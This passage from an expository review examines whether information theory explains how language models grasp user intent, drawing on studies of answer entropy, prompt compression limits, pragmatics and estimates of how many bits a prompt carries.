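In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam and removed a growing share of each case description, by whole sentences, particular facts or single tokens. They sampled 100 answers to each version. Each question has one right answer and the model only chooses a letter, so task variability and rewording account for almost none of the variation in answers. As the text shrank, accuracy fell for every model and entropy rose. More information could also make up for a weaker model. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, did better with the full text than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did with up to 80 percent of it.

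This is good evidence that missing facts make answers less accurate and less consistent, but weaker evidence about unclear intent. Removing a patient's symptoms makes the question harder to answer, but the person asking still wants the same thing, the right answer.

Another experiment used a more open-ended task, encouraging a patient to keep up physical therapy after surgery. Zhang and colleagues converted each of the model's answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how widely 100 answers were spread. More detailed instructions generally narrowed the spread, except when the new details followed from the old ones. Adding unrelated sentences, such as ones about the population of Florida and the most popular sports in Melbourne, widened it. These sentences add no information about the user's intent, so the wider spread must come from how the model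 handles them.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

The same paper contains a clear case of low entropy without understanding. Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare how well six models answer a question once they have read it correctly. They asked each model to describe what various reading-comprehension questions meant, and kept the five that all six models described the same way every time. They then sampled 500 answers per question from each model.

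GPT-4o was right every time. Qwen2 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the same wrong answer to one question all 500 times, so its entropy and accuracy on that question were both zero. Across the five questions, its average entropy was 0.18 bits and its accuracy was 60 percent. Meta's Llama 3 8B had a higher average entropy, 0.54 bits, but was right 78 percent of the time. Anyone who chose between these two models by lower entropy would have picked the less accurate one. Five questions are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

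A model can give consistent answers because it misreads a request the same way every time. Suppose users who type "Write the sales report" are equally likely to want any of the four quarters, but the model always reports on the fourth. The entropy of its answers is zero, yet 75% of users get the wrong report, and 2 bits of information about each user's intent are still missing. High entropy is therefore a useful warning that something needs checking, but low entropy doesn't show that the prompt was clear.

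The entropy also depends on which answers count as the same. Suppose the worker's prompt produces 100 answers, all worded differently, and 25 cover each quarter. If every distinct text counts as a separate answer, the entropy is about 6.6 bits. Grouping the answers by quarter gives 2 bits, and grouping them by topic gives zero, since all of them are sales reports. Grouping by quarter is right for this worker, but only someone who already knows what the worker cares about can tell. In multiple-choice tests, the answer letters determine the grouping in advance, which is one reason researchers like to use such tests.

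### Whether answers follow the intent or the phrasing

The entropy of a model's answers to a single prompt cannot show whether the model would respond differently to a user who wanted something else. Kunievsky and Evans (2026) therefore compare answers across many prompts in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. They propose that a model comprehends intent if its distribution of answers stays the same when the same intent is worded differently and changes when the intent changes.

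For numerical answers $v$, they divide the total variance into three parts, where $I$ is the intent and $p$ is a particular phrasing of it:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v)=\operatorname{Var}_I\big(\mathbb E[v\mid I]\big)+\mathbb E_I\big[\operatorname{Var}_{p\mid I}(\mathbb E[v\mid p])\big]+\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(v\mid p)\big].$$

The first part measures how much the average answer changes with the intent. The second measures how much it changes with the phrasing when the intent stays the same. The third measures how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. Dividing each part by the total gives shares that add up to 1.

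Kunievsky and Evans asked five open models for rough estimates on topics such as transportation, personal finance and nutrition. Each question had 12 versions with different details, which served as the intents, and ten phrasings. GPT-4.1 created the phrasings by translating the question through a series of languages and back into English. Two people checked a sample of 200. One judged that 95 percent of the phrasings kept the original intent, and the other judged that 91 percent did. The models gave about 1.8 million answers.

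Intent accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in answers from the two smallest models, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50 percent for the three larger models. On a question about how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at different times, intent accounted for 3 percent of the variation in the smallest model's answers, and differences between answers to identical prompts accounted for 93 percent. On a question about waiting times, intent accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers.

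Larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. One question asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Gemma 3 27B's answers were around 40 hours, between 60 and 80, or mostly above 100, depending on the phrasing, which accounted for 69 percent of the variation. Small models seem less sensitive to phrasing partly because their answers hardly depend on anything in the prompt.

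When the answers are categories, such as approving or rejecting a loan, variance depends on which numbers one assigns to them. Kunievsky and Evans then use entropy:

$$H(v)=I(I;v)+I(p;v\mid I)+H(v\mid I,p).$$

Suppose a model considers two applicants equally often, with two equally common phrasings of the request. It approves the first applicant under both phrasings but the second under only one. Three quarters of its decisions are approvals, so their entropy is 0.81 bits. The applicant accounts for 0.31 bits of this and the phrasing for 0.5, so most of the variation comes from phrasing, which should not affect the decision. In an experiment with 12 applicants, the smaller Llama models' decisions varied mainly when the same prompt was repeated, while the two Gemma models' decisions depended mainly on the applicant. The largest Llama model responded to the applicant, but also noticeably to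 the phrasing.

This is the most direct of these tools, because the researchers choose the intents and can calculate how much information the answers carry about them. But the prompts state every detail that distinguishes one intent from another, such as the applicant's income. The method therefore tests whether a model uses what a prompt contains, but can't show whether the model would infer something the user left unsaid.

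It also measures consistency rather than correctness, as Kunievsky and Evans point out, so reversing all of a model's loan decisions would not change its shares. If all 12 applicants deserve a loan and the model approves them all, it gets the lowest possible score for intent, because the entropy is zero and the paper's convention sets the share to zero in that case.

The shares depend on the questions, too. Answers about the taxes due on incomes of $20,000 and $2 million differ far more than answers about incomes of $50,000 and $60,000, so the same model gets a larger share for intent with the wider range. Lowering the sampling temperature also changes the shares, because it reduces the variation between answers to identical prompts, especially in small models. The figures of 20 and 50 percent are therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions and settings, but they do not mean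 that a model understands a fifth or a half of what people want.

### Shortening a text for a fixed model

Long prompts take more computation to process, and models sometimes fail to use parts of them. Prompt compression replaces a long text with a shorter one that leads to nearly the same answers. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) calculate how well any method could do this. In their set-up, a user supplies a text and a question about it, and a compressor shortens the text. The model, which cannot be changed, then receives the shortened text and the question.

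For each text $x$ and each possible shorter version $m$, let $r(x,m)$ be the length of $m$ divided by that of $x$, and let $d(x,m)$ be the average error of the model's answers when it works from $m$. The compressor uses version $m$ with probability $z(m\mid x)$. The smallest error at an average relative length of at most $R$ is

$$D^*(R)=\min_z \sum_x p(x)\sum_m z(m\mid x)\,d(x,m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x p(x)\sum_m z(m\mid x)\,r(x,m)\le R.$$

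This is a linear program, because the error and the length are both weighted sums of the unknown probabilities. It has too many unknowns to solve directly, but there is an equivalent form with only one:

$$D^*(R)=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda R+\sum_x p(x)\min_m\big[d(x,m)+\lambda\, r(x,m)\big]\Big\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty on length. For each value of $\lambda$, one picks the version of each text with the lowest total penalty.

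A good compressor doesn't shorten every text by the same amount. For example, a company might have two equally common texts, A and B, each with a version one fifth as long. The model makes no errors with the full texts, but it is wrong 10 percent of the time with the short version of A and 60 percent of the time with the short version of B. The average relative length may be at most 0.6. For any weight on relative length between 0.125 and 0.75, shortening only A minimizes the error rate plus the weighted length. Doing so uses exactly the permitted length and leads to errors in 5 percent of cases. A compressor that shortened each text half the time would use the same length but be wrong in 17.5 percent of cases.

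### How far existing methods fall short

To calculate the limit exactly, Nagle and colleagues used strings of four to ten binary digits as texts, in which each digit had a 90 percent chance of matching the one before. They used seven questions, such as how many 1s the string contains, whether it is a palindrome and what the next digit will probably be. For the language model, they trained a version of Mistral 7B on such questions.

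Most existing methods were far from the limit. One of them, Selective Context, scores each token by $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability a language model assigns to the token given the preceding tokens, and keeps the tokens with the highest scores. In these strings, a digit that repeats the one before carries about 0.15 bits and a digit that differs carries 3.3 bits, so the method tends to keep the digits that differ. This works well if the question is how often the digits change, but a surprising digit is no more useful than any other for counting the 1s.

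Giving a compressor the question in advance therefore helps a great deal. If the question is which digit comes next in the string 110011111, the compressor can send a single 1. If the question is how many 1s there are, it can drop the two 0s but must keep the rest. Without the question, it has to keep enough to answer all seven questions. Nagle and colleagues developed Adaptive QuerySelect, which estimates how likely each token is to matter for the question and keeps those above a threshold, so some texts shrink more than others. It was the only method that beat the best possible compressor without access to the question.

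Ordinary language is much harder to analyze than binary strings. Mistral has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a text of only three tokens has about a billion possible shorter versions. Nagle and colleagues therefore considered only versions that drop tokens from the original, a restriction that had made almost no difference to the limit for binary strings. A text of 15 tokens has 32,768 such versions, counting the full text and the empty one. They tested these versions on ten short texts with four questions each. The best choice of versions gave much smaller errors than the full texts, with about 70 percent fewer tokens when the compressor was given the question and 40 percent fewer when it was not. All the existing methods, including their own, fell well short of this.

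Part of this gap may arise because the calculation chooses the best shortened version by comparing the model's answers with the correct one. With thousands of versions to choose from, some will lead to a good answer by luck, and a practical compressor can't identify them without knowing the answer. The result is a true limit for those ten texts, but it probably exaggerates the room for improvement on new texts.

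For long stories, Nagle and colleagues could only search for good shortened versions, using about 4,000 model calls per text. When the compressor did not know the question, some existing methods outperformed the search at most lengths, so the search had clearly not reached the limit. When the compressor knew the question, the search still found much better versions than any existing method.

### What the limit on compression measures

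The curve resembles Shannon's rate-distortion function, but its "rate" is a ratio of lengths, not an amount of information. A token from Mistral's vocabulary can carry up to about 15 bits, compared with at most one for a binary digit. Cutting the worker's apology for the short notice would lower the rate without losing anything that matters. In Shannon's theory, the engineer also designs both the encoder and the decoder, whereas here the decoder is one particular language model. A different model might need fewer tokens, or different ones, to answer equally well. The curve therefore shows the limit on what a compressor can do for one model and one collection of texts. It does not show how much a person can convey in a prompt of a given length.

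It also depends on how the researchers measure errors. An answer for the binary strings is simply right or wrong, but for ordinary language Nagle and colleagues used two scores, one that counts shared words and one that compares embeddings. In one example, a dog barks at a mailman, and the correct answer to where this happened is "On a quiet street." The shared-word score rates "On a busy street" as fairly good, because three of its four words match, and gives "Outside, where there was hardly any traffic" no credit. Nagle and colleagues write that the ideal measure would agree with people about which texts mean the same, and that nobody has found it yet.

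## The view that understanding a request is not decoding a message

Mguni and colleagues attribute misunderstood requests to limited capacity, and Peng attributes them to what users omit. Both assume that the user has a definite intent before writing the prompt and that the system has to recover that intent from the prompt. Critics argue that people understand one another by reasoning about what a speaker is trying to achieve, using the words as only part of the evidence. A more radical objection is that the speaker may not yet have a finished intent to recover.

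### Meaning and the engineering problem

In 1948, Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation* (Mann, 2023) argues that Shannon never said meaning was irrelevant to communication theory as a whole, and that it isn't. His remark is about what an engineer can ignore when designing equipment, and it leaves open whether the same mathematics can help someone who studies understanding.

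Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, thought that information theory could be applied to meaning. He distinguished three problems: whether the symbols arrive accurately (level A, the technical problem), whether they convey the intended meaning (level B, the semantic problem), and whether that meaning leads the receiver to act as the sender wished (level C, the effectiveness problem). When an office worker types "Write the sales report," the technical problem is whether those characters reach the data center accurately. The semantic problem is whether the system works out which report the worker means, and the effectiveness problem is whether it then writes that report.

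Weaver argued correctly that any limit on accurate transmission also limits understanding and action, because a receiver can only use the symbols that arrive. His argument is an informal version of the data-processing inequality. But it is of little help with typed prompts, whose problems are mostly semantic or practical.

Weaver had only suggestions for those problems. He imagined adding a "semantic receiver" to Shannon's diagram, which would decode each message a second time to suit its audience, and a source of "semantic noise" that distorts meaning. He also supposed that an audience has a capacity, and that exceeding it causes general confusion, much as overloading a channel does. Picca's formula for readers as a channel resembles this idea. Weaver expected the diagram to need no real revision, but he offered no measurements to support this. He also noticed that it is difficult to check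 whether someone has understood, because a hearer who answers "Certainly, I do" to "Do you now understand me?" may have misunderstood the question.

By 1956, researchers in biology, psychology, linguistics and economics were borrowing information theory. In a short editorial, *The Bandwagon*, the theory's inventor, Shannon (1956), warned that it had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but thought that researchers would have to establish each application by experiment and that "translating words to a new domain" was not enough. If people sometimes act like ideal decoders, he wrote, this is "an experimental and not a mathematical fact".

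Calling a language model a decoder also leaves open how well it uses the information it receives. An ideal decoder would do equally well with Peng's JSON prompts and with prompts that gave the same details under ordinary headings, but the models Peng tested in English did much worse with JSON.

### Words as instructions

Many English expressions describe communication as the transfer of objects. People put thoughts into words, get ideas across and find meaning in a text. In *The conduit metaphor*, first published in 1979, Reddy (1993) collected about 140 such expressions and argued that they give a false picture. In his view, a page holds only marks, not thoughts, and readers use those marks as instructions for building a thought out of materials they already have.

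Reddy illustrated this with a story about people who live in separate environments and can exchange only drawings. Alex lives in a forest, builds a wooden rake and sends the others a plan of it. Bob lives among rocks, so he starts making the head out of stone. It turns out heavy, so he concludes that the tool must be for digging up rocks and ends up making a two-pronged pickax. The drawing reached Bob undamaged, but he interpreted it according to his own materials and needs. The people in the story come to understand one another's tools only after a laborious series of exchanges.

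Reddy thought that information theory, properly understood, supported him. In telegraphy, both offices hold the same set of alternatives and the same code, and the signal allows the receiving office to repeat the selection that the sending office made. The line does not transport the message itself. Coyne (2020), in *Place is the code*, quotes Reddy's summary: "Signals do something. They cannot contain anything." Reddy objected that Shannon and Weaver described the theory in misleading words, for instance by using "message" both for what the sender selects and for what comes out at the other end.

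The argument therefore does not undermine mutual information, because intent and prompt can be statistically related without anything travelling inside the words. Reddy's story does challenge the assumption that the user and the system select from the same set of alternatives, since Bob's set contained pickaxes but no leaf rakes.

Grady explains that Reddy also had a practical worry, that the metaphor puts too much responsibility on the speaker and too little on the listener. *problematic metaphors* (McCarty, 2006) quotes Reddy's description of listening as a "difficult and highly creative task of reconstruction and hypothesis testing". Peng treats omissions as the user's failures, which divides the responsibility in the way that worried Reddy.

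Eubanks (2001), in *Understanding metaphors for writing*, defends the metaphor, arguing that people use it less as a theory of language than as an ethical standard for judging how others write and speak. That seems right for some everyday complaints. A colleague who says that the worker should have put the quarter in the prompt is making a fair point about courtesy and effort, and need not believe that sentences literally contain meaning.

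### Codes and evidence

In the 1950s, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed an account of how a listener correctly reconstructs what a speaker means. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to affect the hearer, and intends this to happen through the hearer's recognition of that intention. A dinner guest who yawns from tiredness gives the host evidence of being tired but does not mean anything by it. A guest who fakes an enormous yawn, and wants the host to see that it is fake, means that it is time to go, and the host can understand this even though no dictionary pairs yawns with that message.

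Sperber and Wilson (1986), in *Relevance*, developed this idea into a contrast between two models of communication. In the code model, a code pairs messages with signals. The speaker encodes a message and the hearer decodes it, which is guaranteed to succeed if they share the same code and nothing distorts the signal. Honeybees communicate this way when they dance to tell other bees where to find nectar. In the inferential model, the speaker provides evidence of what they want to convey, and the hearer draws a conclusion from it.

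People can reach the same thought by decoding or by inference. A hearer can decode the sounds of "Mary is early" into the thought that Mary is early, whether or not she is. Someone who knows that either Mary is early or Bob is late, and that Bob is never late, can infer the same thing. No code links those two facts to the conclusion, but they justify it, whereas the sounds alone do not.

Sperber and Wilson accept that a language is a code in that its grammar pairs sounds with the meanings of sentences. But a speaker conveys much more than the meaning of the sentence. "Jones has bought the Times" can mean that Jones bought a copy of the newspaper or the company that publishes it, and hearers usually choose one reading without noticing the other. A speaker can say "Coffee would keep me awake" to refuse an offer of coffee, or to accept it if they need to stay up. Sperber and Wilson hold that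 hearers fill the gap between what the sentence means and what the speaker conveys "not by more coding, but by inference".

A defender of the code model could reply that hearers have additional rules for such cases. Sperber and Wilson agree that rules work for a few words, like "I", which refers to the speaker, and "tomorrow", which refers to the day after the utterance. But no simple rule determines what "he" or "that" refers to, since several candidates usually fit.

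They also describe a case in which inference does serve as decoding. Only two people at a party know that Bob is in Miami. One tells the other, "If Bob is in Miami, I'll leave the party." The partner learns that the speaker will leave, while bystanders learn only the conditional. This works only if both partners use the same hidden premise and rule of inference, and no others. Hearers in ordinary conversation aren't restricted in this way, and people differ widely in what they remember and believe.

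### How a hearer understands "make it shorter"

Suppose the office worker has received a twelve-page sales report and now types "Make it shorter." English grammar and vocabulary establish only that the worker wants something shortened. Deleting a single word from page seven would satisfy the literal request.

A good assistant can work out much more of the meaning by considering why someone would ask for this. The worker has just received the report, so "it" probably means the whole report rather than its title. Hardly anyone would ask for a cut of one word, so the cut should be large enough to make a difference. But the worker could easily have typed "Cut it to one page", which is some evidence that they want a less drastic cut. If the worker mentioned earlier that the board has ten minutes to read the report, the assistant can conclude that it should probably cut the regional tables and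 keep the annual total.

Any of these conclusions may be wrong. For example, the worker may be annoyed that the main result appears on page nine, in which case moving it to the top might help more than cutting anything. Each conclusion also rests on an assumption about the worker, such as that they have a reason for wanting the change and have said enough for the assistant to act on it. Sperber and Wilson describe hearers reasoning this way when they reject an interpretation because it could not be true or would not answer the question.

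The same three words call for something different after a slogan, a bedtime story or a computer program. A table giving the correct response for each request in each situation may omit the decisive fact, such as a ten-minute slot at a board meeting, because its author did not anticipate it.

This is a serious problem for the view that a language model looks up the meaning of a prompt. It is less serious for information theory, because Shannon's idea of a channel is broader than Sperber and Wilson's idea of a code. The probabilities that define a channel can describe how often people who want a four-page report, in a given situation, type "Make it shorter." A receiver who knows these probabilities and the prior can work out how likely each intent is, which is a form of inference.

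The data-processing inequality and Fano's inequality therefore apply whether the receiver looks up meanings in a table or infers them from evidence. The objection is stronger against any use of the noisy-channel coding theorem, which requires a shared code, because the worker and the system never agreed on how much shorter "shorter" means.

### Inference as a rate-distortion problem

In *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) answer Sperber and Wilson directly. They start from the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models in which a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and the listener interprets the words by reasoning about the speaker's choice.

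Their example, taken from an earlier experiment, uses three faces. One has only a mustache, another has glasses and a mustache, and the third has a hat and glasses. The speaker has one of these faces in mind and may say "mustache", "glasses" or "hat". Taken literally, "glasses" fits the second and third faces equally well. But a speaker who meant the third face could have said "hat", which fits no other face, so a listener who hears "glasses" should lean toward the second.

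The model turns this reasoning into a series of rounds. It begins with a literal listener, $L_0$, and each round updates first the speaker and then the listener:

$$S_t(u\mid m)\propto e^{\alpha\,[\log L_{t-1}(m\mid u)-C(u)]},\qquad L_t(m\mid u)\propto S_t(u\mid m)\,P(m).$$

Here $m$ is the meaning, $u$ the word, $P(m)$ the prior and $C(u)$ the cost of saying the word. $\alpha$ determines how strongly the speaker favors words the listener will understand. Suppose the faces are equally likely, the words cost nothing and $\alpha$ is 1. A speaker who means the face with the hat then says "hat" two times in three and "glasses" otherwise. A speaker who means the face with glasses and a mustache says "glasses" half the time and "mustache" half the time. A listener who hears "glasses" therefore assigns the face with glasses and a mustache a probability of 60 percent. Another round of the same reasoning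 raises that probability to 69 percent.

This reasoning can also increase how much information the words convey. A speaker who picks at random among the words that fit conveys about 0.79 bits about which face they mean. If speaker and listener keep reasoning about each other until each face has its own word, the same three words convey 1.58 bits, the maximum possible. Reasoning about the other person can therefore partly replace a codebook agreed in advance.

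Zaslavsky and colleagues then ask what quantity such reasoning optimizes. Let $V=\log L(m\mid u)-C(u)$, which is high when the listener is likely to understand and the word is cheap. They prove that the standard model moves toward a maximum of

$$H(U\mid M)+\alpha\,\mathbb E[V],$$

and they propose a modified version in which speaker and listener minimize

$$I(M;U)-\alpha\,\mathbb E[V].$$

The modified version is a rate-distortion trade-off, since the speaker tries to be understood while conveying as few bits as possible. The two versions treat an uninformative word differently. Suppose the speaker can also say "friend", which fits every face, and $\alpha$ is only 0.5, so there is little pressure to be understood. The speaker in the standard model uses all the available words about equally often, while the speaker in the rate-distortion model always says "friend", which seems closer to what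 an unhelpful person would do.

The proof by Zaslavsky and colleagues shows that another round of reasoning can reduce the standard model's average value of $V$, because the speaker also gains from being less selective about words. Researchers had commonly believed that more rounds could never reduce it.

In the experiment, participants saw the possible targets and a speaker's word, and chose the target they thought the speaker meant. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared both models with these choices, using the value of $\alpha$ and the number of rounds that suited each model best. The correlation was 0.98 for the standard model and 0.97 for the rate-distortion model, so the data do not favor the rate-distortion version and are not evidence that people try to use fewer bits. For most values of $\alpha$, the predictions got worse after the first few rounds, so the participants probably did not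 carry the reasoning far enough for each face to have its own word.

Still, the result shows that at least some inferences about a speaker fit into a rate-distortion model, which answers the claim that inference lies outside information theory. But the model needs a fixed set of meanings, a prior, and a lexicon that specifies which words fit which meanings. The experimenters supplied the meanings and the lexicon, and the modelers assumed a uniform prior. For "Make it shorter," nobody has listed the possible shorter reports, and no lexicon specifies that a ten-minute slot is a reason to leave out regional tables. A researcher could draw up such a list by hand and let the model choose from it, but the researcher would already have done much of the work of understanding the request.

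### Requests from people who have not decided

We have assumed so far that the worker knew what they wanted, but they may only have felt that twelve pages were too many, with no opinion about which ones to cut. In that case, even a perfect reasoner could not work out which shorter report the worker wanted, because the worker had no particular version in mind.

Research on gambling gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people prefer a bet with a high chance of a modest win to one with a low chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second bet when asked what each is worth. The two psychologists later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of looking up a ranking they already had. How the question is asked then affects the answer, since asking about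 price draws attention to the amounts of money.

A similar reversal could occur when people evaluate AI output. A user might choose the shorter of two drafts in a direct comparison but give the longer one a higher score. Neither answer has to be a distorted report of a stable preference. But the gambling experiments do not show how often this happens with prompts, and some preferences are clearly stable, such as that of a worker who needs third-quarter figures for tomorrow's meeting.

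In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues apply related ideas from psychology to language models. They distinguish a goal, such as having a toast for Taylor's retirement party, from an intention, which includes some idea of how to reach it. Intentions take shape while people work, as when a writer plans a little, writes a little, reads the result and changes the plan. Research on software has mostly taken the intention for granted, and with a button that makes text bold, it matters little how the user came to want bold text.

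A language model lets the user skip most of this work. Someone can type "Write a toast for Taylor" and receive a complete speech without having considered whether it should be funny, how long it should last or whether to mention golf. Subramonyam and colleagues call the distance between such an initial intention and an effective prompt the "gulf of envisioning", and they describe three difficulties that contribute to it:

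- Users may not know how the task should be done. Shortening a two-page text to one page involves many choices about what to keep, and a person who does not make the cuts may never notice those choices. Subramonyam and colleagues call this the capability gap.
- In the instruction gap, users have trouble expressing their intentions in words that lead the model to the result they want.
- The intentionality gap appears when the output arrives. Users who never planned the text have little to compare it with, so they find it hard to say whether the model could do better, or how.

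The channel model fits the instruction gap well, because the user knows what they want and has trouble conveying it, but it does not fit the capability and intentionality gaps well, because the user has not fully formed the intent. For example, if the user had not yet considered whether golf belonged in the toast, it would be misleading to say that the prompt omitted Taylor's love of golf.

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* combines earlier research with an analysis of three existing interfaces. It does not measure how often users start with an unfinished intent, but it cites a suggestive study of artists drawing still lifes. Artists who rearranged the objects and looked at them from different sides before drawing produced work that experts judged more original than that of artists who concentrated on execution.

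*Intent Signal Theory* explicitly assumes the opposite, that the user's intent exists before the prompt and remains the fixed standard for judging the output. Peng also assumes that organizing an intent under headings makes more of it explicit without adding to it. Subramonyam and colleagues propose similar aids, such as a tool that asks "who is your audience?", but expect them to help users develop their intentions. When participants in Peng's study corrected an expanded prompt and became more satisfied, they may have restored details they had wanted all along or decided on them while reading, and the satisfaction scores fit both explanations. Peng presents the assumption as a modeling choice to be judged by the theory's predictions, but tests that use a written specification in place of the user's intent cannot show whether users had that intent beforehand.

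### An undecided intent as a probability distribution

Information theorists can reply that they already represent intent by probabilities, so they can represent an undecided user the same way. If the worker is equally likely to end up wanting the version with the regional tables or the one without, the uncertainty is 1 bit.

The calculation is correct, but it gives the same answer whether the worker is undecided about the tables or has decided and hasn't said so. A worker who has decided can supply the missing bit by typing "without the tables", but an undecided worker cannot supply it by writing a more careful prompt and might do better to look at both versions.

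One can refine the model by treating the worker's state of mind, including the indecision, as the message. The worker might type, "I'm not sure about the tables, so show me both." This prompt conveys a definite fact about the worker, and the usual theorems apply to it. The theorems limit how well the system can learn the worker's current state, but they do not predict how that state will change after the worker sees the drafts.

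The change matters because the response can influence what the user wants. Suppose the worker has no idea how the shorter report should begin. The system picks one of four possible openings at random, and the worker adopts it. The prompt conveyed no information about the opening, yet the response always matches the worker's later intent, and the two share 2 bits of mutual information. The data-processing inequality does not apply here because the later intent depends on the response. So a minimum error rate that Fano's inequality gives for the intent before the prompt need not hold for the intent after the response.

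Such a perfect match may or may not be a success. The draft may have helped the worker recognize a good opening. But Subramonyam and colleagues cite research showing that people become fixated on the first solution they see and stop looking for alternatives. The worker might have preferred another of the four openings if the system had shown them all. The first opening and the final choice have the same probabilities in both cases, so the mutual information is the same whether the draft helped the worker or caused fixation. To measure the error, a researcher would first have to decide whether the standard is what the worker wanted before the draft, what they accepted afterward, or what they would have chosen after seeing all four openings.

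Reversals like those Lichtenstein and Slovic found can also produce conflicting probabilities for what a user wants. If 60 percent of users choose the shorter draft in a direct comparison, but 60 percent score the longer one higher, the probability that a user wants the shorter draft is 0.6 by one method and 0.4 by the other. Adding the method of asking to the model as a variable makes the probabilities consistent, but it does not determine which method shows what users want.

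## How many bits a prompt can carry and how many a task needs

On the capacity view, a prompt may be too narrow a channel to convey what a person wants, even if they have decided exactly what that is. Whether it is too narrow depends on how much information a prompt can carry and how much the request needs, and we can estimate both roughly.

### The room in a text

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6$ bits. A prompt of 100 tokens can then carry up to about 1,660 bits, enough to distinguish about $2^{1{,}660}$ messages, a number with 500 digits.

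Ordinary English carries much less. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts the actual figure at 1.0 to 1.5 bits. Shannon estimated about 1 bit per character in a 1951 study of printed English. That makes English nearly 80 percent redundant, compared with his 1948 estimate of 50 percent. The later figure is higher because it accounts for grammar and subject matter, which make text predictable over longer stretches.

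An English token averages roughly four characters, so at about one bit per character, 100 tokens of ordinary prose carry about 400 bits. The ceiling of 1,660 bits is higher because it counts every string of tokens as a possible message, and nearly all of these strings are gibberish. The 400-bit figure describes how people usually write, and a prompt can exceed it. For example, including a random 100-digit number adds about 332 bits.

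Both figures measure uncertainty about the text. Some of that uncertainty comes from greetings and choices between synonyms, so the figures are upper limits on how much the text reveals about the intent.

### How fast people produce information

A person also needs time to write a prompt. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on information at about 10 bits per second in a wide range of tasks. Their main example is an expert typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, by saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 (roughly $2^{10}$) different strings of letters in the next second.

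Slow fingers do not seem to be the cause, since perception alone is also slow. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of nearly 12 bits per second. Other activities in the survey range from 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects.

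Such a rate can be defined only for a particular task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder doesn't count. Zheng and Meister point out that without a task, the entropy of someone's behavior has no definite value, because it grows as the measurements become more precise. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei considers the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. This objection matters little for prompts, because their text carries no information about how users control their leg muscles.

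Speech seems faster. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading 15 texts aloud, in 17 languages. They estimated each language's average information per syllable from separate written sources and multiplied it by the number of syllables spoken per second. Syllables range from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese, but people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. The resulting rates averaged 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.

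Zheng and Meister object that this figure still contains much redundancy, because it accounts only for the dependence between syllables within a word. They calculate 13 bits per second for spoken English, assuming 160 words a minute and one bit per character. Most of the threefold gap therefore seems to come from how much predictability each calculation includes.

The typist was copying, and the speakers were reading texts they had practiced. Someone who has to work out what to say will be slower, perhaps much slower. But a user who composes at a tenth of the typist's rate still produces 60 bits a minute and can write for longer than a minute. Users can also paste in a document instead of typing.

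### How many bits a request needs

If both sides have the same numbered list of equally likely requests, the minimum number of bits needed to name one is the base-2 logarithm of the list's length. The table gives this minimum for several cases, along with the fewest tokens that could carry it and the time needed to convey it at 10 bits per second.

| What the user wants | Bits | Fewest tokens | Time at 10 bits per second |
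|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight reports | 3 | 1 | 0.3 seconds |
| Ten items in one particular order | 22 | 2 | 2 seconds |
| One of all the requests that a billion people would make in a century at one request per second each | 61 | 4 | 6 seconds |
| One exact letter of 500 words | about 2,500 | 151 | 4 minutes |

Real prompts are longer than this because the system has no such list. "Sales, third quarter" takes 20 characters to convey 3 bits because English must also be able to express every other request. Still, the third row suggests that a sentence or two can carry enough bits for nearly any request.

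The last row is an exception. If a user would accept only one exact letter, describing it takes about as much information as the letter contains, so the user might as well type it. Hardly anyone is that demanding, and a user who would accept one in every million plausible letters has to convey only about 20 bits. As in rate-distortion theory, the number of bits a task needs depends on which outcomes the user would find good enough.

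With $K$ equally likely tasks, the theorem of Mguni and colleagues guarantees some error only if $B$, the limit on the information about the task that reaches the solver, is more than 1 bit below $\log_2 K$. If all 400 bits of a 100-token prompt concerned the task and the system preserved them, $K$ would have to exceed $2^{401}$ for the theorem to guarantee any error. The length of the text therefore almost never limits a prompt.

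Mguni and colleagues write that $B$ measures effective task information rather than context length, and that a longer context may not raise it if safety constraints, style conventions or the structure of language keep the information low. That is a fair defense of the theorem, but it means that something other than prompt size must keep $B$ low. The user may not bother to explain, may not know which details the system needs, or may explain everything to a model that misinterprets it.

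### How much a model can take in

Mguni and colleagues suggest that the model's internal representation may also be too small. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much fits by testing how much text a model can recover from a single input vector, the list of numbers that normally represents one token.

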